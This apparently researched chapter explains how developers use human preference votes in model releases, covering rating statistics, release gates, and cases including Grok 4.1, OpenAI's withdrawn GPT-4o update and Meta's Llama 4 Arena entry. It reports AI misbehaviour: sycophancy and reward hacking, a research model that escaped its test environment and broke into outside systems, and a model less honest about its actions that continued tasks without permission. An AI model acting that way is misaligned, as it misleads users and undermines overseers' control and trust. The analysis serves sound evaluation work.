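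Statistical corrections for the winner's curse exist, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that some overcorrect when the candidates are close and the samples small, which is also when the curse is worst. A new comparison is more dependable, in which the developer tests the best of the ten against the current system on fresh prompts and reports only the result of that test.

### More than two systems

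With ten candidates and several older versions, comparing every pair takes a lot of votes. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each system one score and predicts the result of any pairing from the gap between the two scores. It uses the same formula as the reward model, but with one score per system instead of one per response. Software chooses the scores that make the observed votes most likely. If A wins 60% of decided votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Arena relies on this property to rank language models that have never been compared directly.

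Elo points, which come from chess, express the same scores on a different scale:

Elo difference = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The published win rate of 64.78%, discussed in the next section, corresponds to a lead of about 106 Elo points. The candidate's 54.5% of decided votes corresponds to a lead of 32 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 55. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every system's rating would not change any predicted win rate.

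The scale also shows how small losses add up over successive releases. A system with a 47% win rate against its predecessor is 21 points behind it. If a developer releases five such systems in a row, each compared with the one before, the rating model predicts that the fifth will be 104 points behind the original and will beat it 35% of the time.

Bradley-Terry scores are less reliable for closely related systems. In the Arena data, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues found that, for versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which would turn a predicted 55% win rate into 57%. The estimate fell to 1.21 when they kept all the ties. A smaller set of newer votes gave a much less certain estimate in the same direction.

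Thurstone's formula offers an explanation, because it allows the impressions that two objects make to be correlated. Two versions of one assistant share most of their habits, so their impressions rise and fall together, and the choice depends on the few details that differ. A small advantage in those details then wins more votes than it would against an unrelated system. For a release decision, direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated a win rate to within 3 points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many were collected.

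### When preferences run in circles

Comparisons of three or more systems can produce cycles, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank the systems A, B, C; a third care most about brevity and rank them B, C, A; and a third care most about tone and rank them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time with two thirds of the vote. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three systems the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split in every pairing.

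The model can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. It requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a case that breaks this rule. With figures chosen to fit that case, A wins 55% of votes against B and 55% against C, while B wins 73% against C. A beats both rivals, but the model ranks B first because B's large win over C raises B's score, and it predicts that A would win only about 47% of votes against B. A developer that used the scores to choose a release would pick B, even though raters prefer A in a direct comparison.

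Xing then looked for cycles in 15,001 decided Arena votes on 32 systems. If the model held exactly, the log-odds around any loop of systems would sum to zero. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The departure is statistically significant but small, and Xing noted that pooling different prompts and raters could produce it.

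Model judges may add inconsistencies of their own. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) linked cycles in their verdicts to the position effect, which is another reason to show them each pair in both orders.

Preferences can form a cycle over several releases, though not in a single test of one candidate against the current system. If B replaces C and A later replaces B, each with a clear win, users might still prefer C to A. The developer can find this out only by including an older version in the comparison from time to time.

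## How a preference result enters a release decision

In the invented example, the candidate had a win rate of 54%, and chance is unlikely to explain its lead, but the developer still has to decide whether to release it. Raters judged single responses to ordinary prompts, and they blamed factual errors for 180 of the candidate's losses. The developer needs other tests for what raters could not see, and a rule for what to do when the results conflict with the raters' votes.

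### The usual order of tests

Developers generally run cheap automatic tests first, followed by rater comparisons, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, a live test with a small share of users and a staged rollout to everyone else. The order varies and some tests can run at the same time, but the safety evaluations should finish before any user receives the candidate.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's release process. OpenAI published it that May, days after withdrawing an overly flattering ChatGPT update. The company first runs automatic tests of a candidate model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to the model, which they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations include blocking checks, which stop a release if the model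 fails them, whatever its other results. At the time, these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The last step is a live test with a small number of users. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the product. These preference votes come late in the process, whereas a developer that pays raters can get a preference result before any user tries the candidate model.

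| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Wrong answers to questions with known answers, cost, speed | Qualities with no correct answer, such as tone |
| Rater comparison | Which responses people prefer on ordinary prompts | Rare harms, effects of long use |
| Safety evaluation | Dangerous responses to prompts designed to provoke them | Harms nobody thought to test |
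| Hands-on testing | Odd habits that emerge over long conversations | How common those habits are |
| Live test | Whether people complain or stop using the product over several weeks | Harm that users do not notice |
| Staged rollout | Problems in uses too unusual to appear in a small live test | Problems that take months to develop |

### What the other tests add

Suppose the candidate gives a dangerous response to one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A comparison on 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous response. If the product answers ten million prompts a day, though, users will receive about 1,000 of them each day. A safety evaluation concentrates on the prompts most likely to produce dangerous responses. If the candidate fails on 2% of those prompts, a set of 500 will produce about ten failures, enough to notice and study.

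Automatic tests can measure cost and speed, which votes in a blind comparison don't. Users don't always prefer responses that took more computation. On Showdown, a ranking by the data company Scale AI in which people vote during their own conversations, GPT-5 placed lower as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. Users may have disliked the wait, the style of the answers or something else, but the ranking doesn't show which.

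Some reactions appear only when people lose the system they are used to. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that the new model was "cold" or "blunt", and many objected that OpenAI had hidden the old one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then made the old model available again. Raters in a side-by-side test could have noticed the colder style, but they are usually asked which response is better, and a person can prefer the new response and still mind losing the old assistant. A live test would be more likely to detect this if it lasted several weeks and users could not switch back.

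A developer runs a live test to decide whether to release a new system, so the test needs a control group that keeps the current one, as in Google's live experiments. A staged rollout looks similar, but it starts after the developer has decided to release. The developer gradually raises the share of users who get the new system, so that a problem discovered late harms fewer people. Each step is useful only if the developer waits long enough to see the effects and can still switch users back.

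### Three ways to decide

The simplest rule is a win-rate threshold. A developer might release any candidate whose 95% interval for win rate is entirely above 50%, or above 47% if the candidate is cheaper and only needs to be not noticeably worse. Google describes a strict version for Search, where it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. A threshold fixed in advance is hard to change afterwards to suit the results. But it gives every vote the same weight, so a vote won by a neater list can cancel out a vote lost to a wrong legal deadline.

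A weighted score brings in other results. Suppose fact-checkers find serious errors in 7% of the candidate's answers to factual questions, compared with 4% for the current system. The developer could calculate:

Score = (win rate − 50) − w · (increase in serious errors) = 4 − 3w

Both terms are in percentage points, and w is how many points of win rate the developer would give up to avoid one point of serious errors. The score is +1 with w = 1, so the candidate is released, but −2 with w = 2, so it is not. The break-even weight is 1.33, and a developer that picks w after seeing the results can get whichever decision it wants.

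Fixing the weight beforehand solves that problem, but a large enough gain in preference can still offset any amount of harm. With w = 2, a candidate that won 65% of comparisons would pass even if serious errors rose by seven points, from 4% to 11%. This rule may be acceptable for trading speed against style, but it is a poor one for advice on medication doses.

Under the third rule, the developer considers the preference result only if the candidate passes every blocking check, so no win rate can make up for a failed check. This seems the best default for a general assistant, because the people who enjoy the better responses are often not the people hurt by the errors.

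Blocking checks can reject acceptable candidates by chance. If a developer runs ten independent checks and each has a 3% chance of failing an acceptable candidate, about a quarter of acceptable candidates will fail at least one. The developer can allow a single repeat of a failed check on fresh prompts, as long as it sets that rule in advance. Checks also cover only the problems someone anticipated. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy in April 2025. Some of its expert testers thought the update felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other results were positive.

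### How an average hides a serious loss

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts in the invented example ask about legal deadlines, and the votes divide like this:

| Prompts | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal deadlines | 6 | 40 | 4 | 16% |
| Everything else | 474 | 360 | 116 | 56% |
| All | 480 | 400 | 120 | 54% |

The candidate does terribly on deadlines, but this lowers its overall win rate by only two points. Even if it had lost all 50 of those comparisons, its win rate would still be 53.2%. A smaller group of comparisons has less effect on the average, however much is at stake for the people affected. A tenant who misses a deadline may lose her deposit, while most of the other votes are about whether an email reads well.

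If a subject where errors are costly is rare in real use, reweighting the results to match real use still gives it little influence on the overall win rate. The developer has to list such subjects before the test begins, collect extra prompts for each, and give each its own limit. The extra prompts are needed because, with only 50, a drop in the win rate to 16% is obvious, but a drop to 40% could easily be chance.

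### Grok 4.1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided one of the clearest published examples of a preference test before a release. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company sent preliminary builds of its new chatbot model to a growing share of traffic on its website, its mobile apps and the social network X from 1 to 14 November 2025. It did not announce this at the time. Throughout the two weeks it ran blind pairwise evaluations against the model then in use, and the new model was the preferred one in 64.78% of them. On 17 November xAI made Grok 4.1 available to all users.

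The design has two strengths. The prompts came from live traffic, so nobody at xAI could tilt the result by writing prompts that suited the new model, and the baseline was the system users would otherwise have had. The margin is also much larger than in the invented example.

xAI left out most of what a reader would need to interpret the number. It did not publish how many comparisons it ran, how it chose them, who voted or what instructions they had. The sample size probably matters least. With 1,000 independent votes the 95% interval would be about 62% to 68%, still far above an even split. But the second decimal place would be meaningful only with tens of millions of votes.

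The treatment of ties matters more, because the same 64.78% could describe quite different improvements depending on how xAI counted them. Suppose 44% of votes were ties, the rate Bakshi and colleagues found between versions of one model on Arena. If xAI dropped the ties, the new model won 64.78% of decided votes, and counting each tie as half a win would lower its win rate to about 58%. If xAI already counted ties as half a win, the new model won about 76% of decided votes.

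The figure is also hard to interpret because it comes from "preliminary builds". If xAI changed the model during the fortnight, the figure may mix results from several versions, and none of them is necessarily identical to the one it released. Later builds would probably count for more, since they reached more traffic. xAI also gave no reasons for the votes and no breakdown by type of prompt, so readers can't tell from the figure which users gained or whether any lost.

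In the announcement, xAI also reported fewer factual errors on a sample of real information-seeking questions and on a public test of 500 biography questions. For both tests, xAI gave web search to the version that answers without lengthy reasoning and compared it with Grok 4 Fast, which may not have been the baseline in the preference test. Grok 4.1's reasoning version also led the public Arena ranking with a score of 1483, 31 points above the best model from any other company. By the Elo formula, it should win about 54% of decided votes against that model.

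### What the model card added

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a separate document published the same day, reported the results for honesty and sycophancy. xAI measured honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The test gives a model an incentive to lie, separately checks what the model treats as true, and counts how often its answer contradicts that.

In the sycophancy test, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. In xAI's example, the user names three of the four elements in sodium bicarbonate and thinks the fourth is nitrogen. The correct answer is hydrogen, but a sycophantic model agrees with the user. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the score as the relative change in accuracy when users add hints like this.

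| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on both dishonesty and sycophancy. On 1,000 questions, a rise in dishonesty from 43% to 49% is unlikely to be chance, though a rise to 46% could be. Sycophancy scores rose much more, to about three times their previous level. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic had reduced both problems. That may be true if the training improved on an earlier stage of Grok 4.1 without bringing it back to Grok 4's level. But xAI did not mention in the text that the new model did worse than the old one. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* drew attention to the rise.

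To prevent these problems in Grok 4, xAI relied mainly on instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation. For Grok 4.1, it also described training the model against them, and it had trained the model for style and personality as well. Any of these changes could have contributed. No one outside xAI can tell whether agreeable answers helped produce the 64.78%, because the company published no reasons for the votes.

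A blocking check might not have stopped this release, depending on how xAI wrote it. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company's risk framework set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK. If that limit still applied in November, Grok 4.1 passed at 49%, even though it was less honest than its predecessor. With 1,000 questions, its true rate could have been anywhere from 46% to 52%. A rule against releasing a model more than three points worse than its predecessor would have blocked the version with reasoning. Developers need both kinds of limit, because a purely relative rule would let quality slip by up to three points at every release.

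A limit also cannot block a release if the developer can explain it away after seeing the result. According to the same post, a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be good reasons to think the risk was low, but if so, xAI should have written an exception for coding models into the framework beforehand.

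According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), by April 2026 the company was lowering a model's reward during training when another model judged its behaviour harmful, for example deceptive or sycophantic. xAI had also modified the MASK test, so later scores may not be comparable with those in the table.

### Other published results

Other developers have published less about their votes. OpenAI confirmed that its live tests included side-by-side preferences, but it gave no figures for the update it withdrew and reported only that users who tried the model seemed to like it. Google publishes how many side-by-side experiments it runs on Search, but not how the votes split.

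Outside evaluators sometimes give more detail. Prolific's *GPT-5.6 joins the Humaine leaderboard* covers 199 conversations in which people compared two OpenAI models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among raters who picked a side, Terra won 74% of votes on how well it did the task, 71% on how smoothly the conversation went and 61% on communication style. The lead on style is the smallest and least certain of the three. Even if raters had picked a side in all 199 conversations, its 95% confidence interval would run from 54% to 68%.

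A breakdown like this is much more useful for a release decision than one overall figure. Terra's advantage seems to come more from how well it does the task than from its style. If it had won by a large margin on style and a small one on the task, a developer should check more carefully whether the model had really improved.

### OpenAI's release reviews in 2026

OpenAI has since made its reviews stricter. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the resulting changes that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now moves from research to use by employees, and then to public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

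Employee use is a kind of live test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that before employees get the model for everyday work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around safety restrictions and checks its behaviour by replaying records of past coding sessions. Staff then use it with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI considers what it learns when deciding whether to release the model. This can reveal behaviour over long tasks that a vote on one response would miss. However, employees are not typical users, and few will ask about matters such as a tenant's deposit.

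Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts its monitors raised during employee use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held models back, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The plainest blocking check is the rule for the most severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026,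 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

These reviews are designed for cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control, so a candidate that gives tenants the wrong deadline could pass all of them. OpenAI made a commitment more relevant to ordinary quality in May 2025, when it said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It accepted that some of these decisions would have to rest on approximate measures or testers' judgement. This is sensible, although it gives the decision-maker a good deal of discretion.

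### Deciding on the example candidate

Under a simple threshold, the developer would release the candidate, because its interval runs from 51.1% to 56.9%. The developer should first check that this figure reflects what its users do with the model. The candidate does better on writing than on coding, so if most real use were coding, its lead could disappear and there would be little reason to release it.

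If the product's users mostly use it for writing, the main worry is correctness, where the candidate lost 180 votes and won 70. That margin justifies checking how often each system makes serious errors, which the votes can't measure because raters missed some errors and imagined others. The developer writes 2,000 new factual questions with known answers, including many on the subjects that raters complained about, and gives them to both systems. Fact-checkers who don't know which system wrote an answer count the serious errors, meaning those that could harm the user's health or cause them to lose money or a legal right.

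The developer decides in advance that the candidate passes if the 95% interval excludes an increase of 1.5 percentage points or more. The check could turn out in several ways, of which three are:

| Current system's serious errors | Candidate's serious errors | Increase (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (4.0%) | 82 (4.1%) | 0.1 points (−1.1 to 1.3) | Release, if other checks pass |
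| 80 (4.0%) | 140 (7.0%), mostly from one subject | 3.0 points (1.6 to 4.4) | Fix and test again |
| 80 (4.0%) | 240 (12.0%), across all subjects | 8.0 points (6.3 to 9.7) | Reject |

With 82 errors, the candidate is about as accurate as the current system, but the developer should still review the 180 losses to find out why raters complained so often. If most of the supposed errors were trivial or were not errors, the two results are consistent and the developer can base the release decision on the preference win. If most were real and serious, the new questions probably didn't cover the subjects where the candidate is weak, and the developer should not release it yet.

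If the candidate makes 140 serious errors, what the developer should do depends on what those errors are about. Suppose 70 of them concern legal deadlines, compared with 10 of the current system's 80. Each system then makes 70 serious errors on everything else, so the whole increase comes from legal deadlines. The developer could have the candidate look up deadlines in an official source before answering. It could also send legal questions to the current system, but then it would have to test how reliably the software recognises them. If the software misses one in ten, some tenants will still get the candidate's wrong answers.

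The repaired version is a new candidate. Looking things up may make its responses slower, longer or more hesitant, and raters may no longer prefer them. The developer therefore can't carry over the old 54% and needs to check the repair on fresh deadline questions and run a new side-by-side comparison on fresh prompts.

The 240 errors are spread over every subject, so there is no single fault to repair. The candidate may be answering confidently where the current system would reply "I don't know", and changing that could mean retraining it. The developer should reject this version, but can use what it learned from the 210 wins for better organisation to try to reproduce that quality in the next one.

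The result may also fall between these cases. An increase of one point, for example, would have an interval from about −0.3 to 2.3, which neither passes the check nor shows that the candidate is worse. The developer should then ask more questions before deciding, and should plan for this possibility at the start.

If the candidate passes, the developer can give it to 1% of users for four weeks, with a control group on the current system. It would compare the two groups' complaints, how often people ask the same question again and how many come back. None of these measures will reliably reveal a wrong deadline. The tenant may give the answer a thumbs-up and learn of the mistake two months later, when her landlord keeps the deposit. The developer should also have fact-checkers examine a random sample of answers from the live test, plus additional answers to legal and medical questions. It should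 keep the current system running until the rollout is complete, so that it can move users back the same day if serious errors exceed the limit.

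## When systems are selected for being preferred

The developer in the invented example will compare its next candidate with whichever system won this time, and may also train that candidate on responses that users liked. Over several releases, its systems will develop more of the qualities that win votes. Much of what wins votes is usefulness, but a response can also win by flattering the user, sounding certain or being long. As the developer selects harder for preference, a win becomes weaker evidence that users are better off.

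### Why a measure weakens when it becomes a target

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) relates this problem to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A simple model shows how this can happen with votes. Suppose a candidate's score with raters is S = U + A, where U is how useful its responses are and A is appeal that doesn't help the user. If U and A vary independently between candidates and follow normal distributions, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest score, then on average:

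Useful share of the winner's lead = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_A²)

Here σ_U and σ_A are the standard deviations of U and A. Suppose the developer picks the best of ten candidates. At first, the candidates differ mainly in usefulness: σ_U is 3 points of win rate and σ_A is 1. The winner leads the average candidate by about 4.9 points, and 90% of that lead comes from usefulness. A few years later, every candidate answers most questions well, but some flatter users much more than others, so σ_U is 1 and σ_A is 3. The winner still leads by about 4.9 points, but only 10% of that lead comes from usefulness.

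The result is worse if the more appealing candidates also tend to be less useful. This can easily happen, because a model can't agree with a mistaken user and also answer correctly. If the correlation between U and A is −0.5 in the second case, the winner will on average be slightly less useful than the average candidate, even though it leads by about 4 points in the votes.

A fresh comparison with new prompts and raters removes the part of a winner's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from flattery, because the new raters will probably like flattery as much as the old ones did.

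### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update is the best-documented case. OpenAI had already released several updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

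Some of the fullest evidence about the choice of version comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had created many versions of the update. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave these to some users in a live test. Four employees said the clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day.

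OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good. The main warning came from staff who talked to the model before launch. In OpenAI's account, some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to test, and some were more worried about tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times described a more specific warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that staff had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a specific reason to delay the launch.

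OpenAI launched the update because users in the live test had liked it. Events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
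- **Friday 2 May:** It published its detailed explanation and called the launch "the wrong call".

The live test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result was partly confirmation that the training had worked. A developer that trains on one kind of feedback should judge the release on something else, such as whether the advice was correct.

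The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG, released in late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison between GG and HH, the withdrawn version, could show which one users preferred, but not that both flattered them too much.

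### What outsiders infer about the cause

Outsiders have drawn firmer conclusions than OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the episode reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. On this reading, the model learned to please users immediately instead of helping them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its published explanation, OpenAI said only that the ratings likely contributed and that other changes may have too.

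User ratings are a plausible explanation for the flattery, but nobody has publicly shown how much of it they caused. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model with all the other changes but without the new reward, and its post describes no such experiment.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automatic tests and the live test overrule the staff's impressions. OpenAI largely accepted this criticism. But testers should not always be able to overrule users, because they sometimes simply dislike a change. Here their concern deserved much more weight because it was about a known risk that the other tests did not measure.

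### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the live test looked good. Public evidence from late 2026 suggests it has kept at least part of that promise.

The best evidence is OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue a task without asking the user's permission. Deception was one of the problems on OpenAI's 2025 list. But the model had also done badly on formal alignment tests, and Zeff doesn't mention a live test in which users liked it. The case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would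 reject a popular model because its testers felt uneasy.

OpenAI has also reduced sycophancy, according to company figures reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. In targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, compared with under 6% for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

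The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This gave staff a reason to value the kind of result that had misled them in April, though it does not prove that OpenAI made its models more flattering again.

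There is no public example of OpenAI withholding a model for being too flattering, but this is weak evidence that it never did, because a company can reject a version without announcing it. Outsiders would also struggle to check. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit of ChatGPT-5 and GPT-4o, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. Unless a company discloses its updates, an outside test applies only to the version running that day.

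### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to pursue votes. In April 2025, Meta entered its model Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the voting site Chatbot Arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that Meta's public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Chatbot Arena.

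Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for conversation. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the model people could download. *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that the released version came well behind the leading models when LMArena ranked it.

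The votes for the experimental version probably reflected real preferences. If Meta had released that version, its rank would have fairly described what Arena's visitors liked. But the rank would not have shown whether a more expressive chatbot was more useful, particularly to people who weren't comparing chatbots.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a much broader criticism of the leaderboard. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on it. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the weeks before Llama 4, or 43 if versions on the separate leaderboard for images are included. A developer could test many versions in this way and publish only the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of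 the findings:

| Subject | Singh, Nan and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few favoured companies | Any developer, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Gain from publishing the best score | About 50 points from 20 versions in one passage, about 100 from 10 in another | About 11 points from 50 versions, after 3,000 votes |
| Two identical copies of one model | Scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them | A difference within the margin of error |
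| Training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, with no human votes |

LMArena is probably right that luck alone cannot add 50 or 100 points after thousands of votes. With 3,000 decided votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, and the highest of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also objected in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixed this luck with real differences between versions, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in.

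But the two sides were partly arguing about different things. LMArena thought it was legitimate to help a developer find the version people like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues worried that developers would tune their models to Arena's visitors without making them better in general. Collecting more votes would not settle that disagreement, because a version that suits Arena's visitors will keep winning their votes.

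The training experiment is some evidence for the researchers' concern. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena's objection to ArenaHard is fair, because although ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that training can target this kind of test, but not how many human votes the resulting model would win.

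Arena has since changed its rules, mostly in ways that address the Llama 4 case. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) announced that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public ranking.

By April 2026, any model first tested in private had a preliminary score until it received enough fresh votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

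These rules should stop another developer from doing what Meta did. They do not adopt the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every private result and to limit how many versions of a model a developer can test, for instance to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later revision of the policy, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Readers of the ranking therefore can't tell how many versions a company tried before it found the one that scored best.

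### Experiments on agreement and approval

The two cases suggest that people reward a pleasing style. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving people chatbots that agree with them to different degrees.

The newest experiment compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth without special instructions. They first measured how often each gave the correct answer to factual questions after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to change its mind. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version each. Participants rated it on five-point scales:

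| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Their ratings did not distinguish between the ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one, which almost always gave up the truth under pressure. A developer relying on ratings like these could not have known that the sycophantic version was far less reliable.

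The experiment does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions that had no correct answer. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbots' help. A model rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups, so the more accurate version had no clear benefit there either.

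In another 2026 experiment, what people liked also differed from what they thought had helped them. According to the Korean blog Prism Agenda, Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss their own relationship problems with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that affirmed their views, some used one that challenged them, and the rest used a popular model with its normal settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the affirming one.

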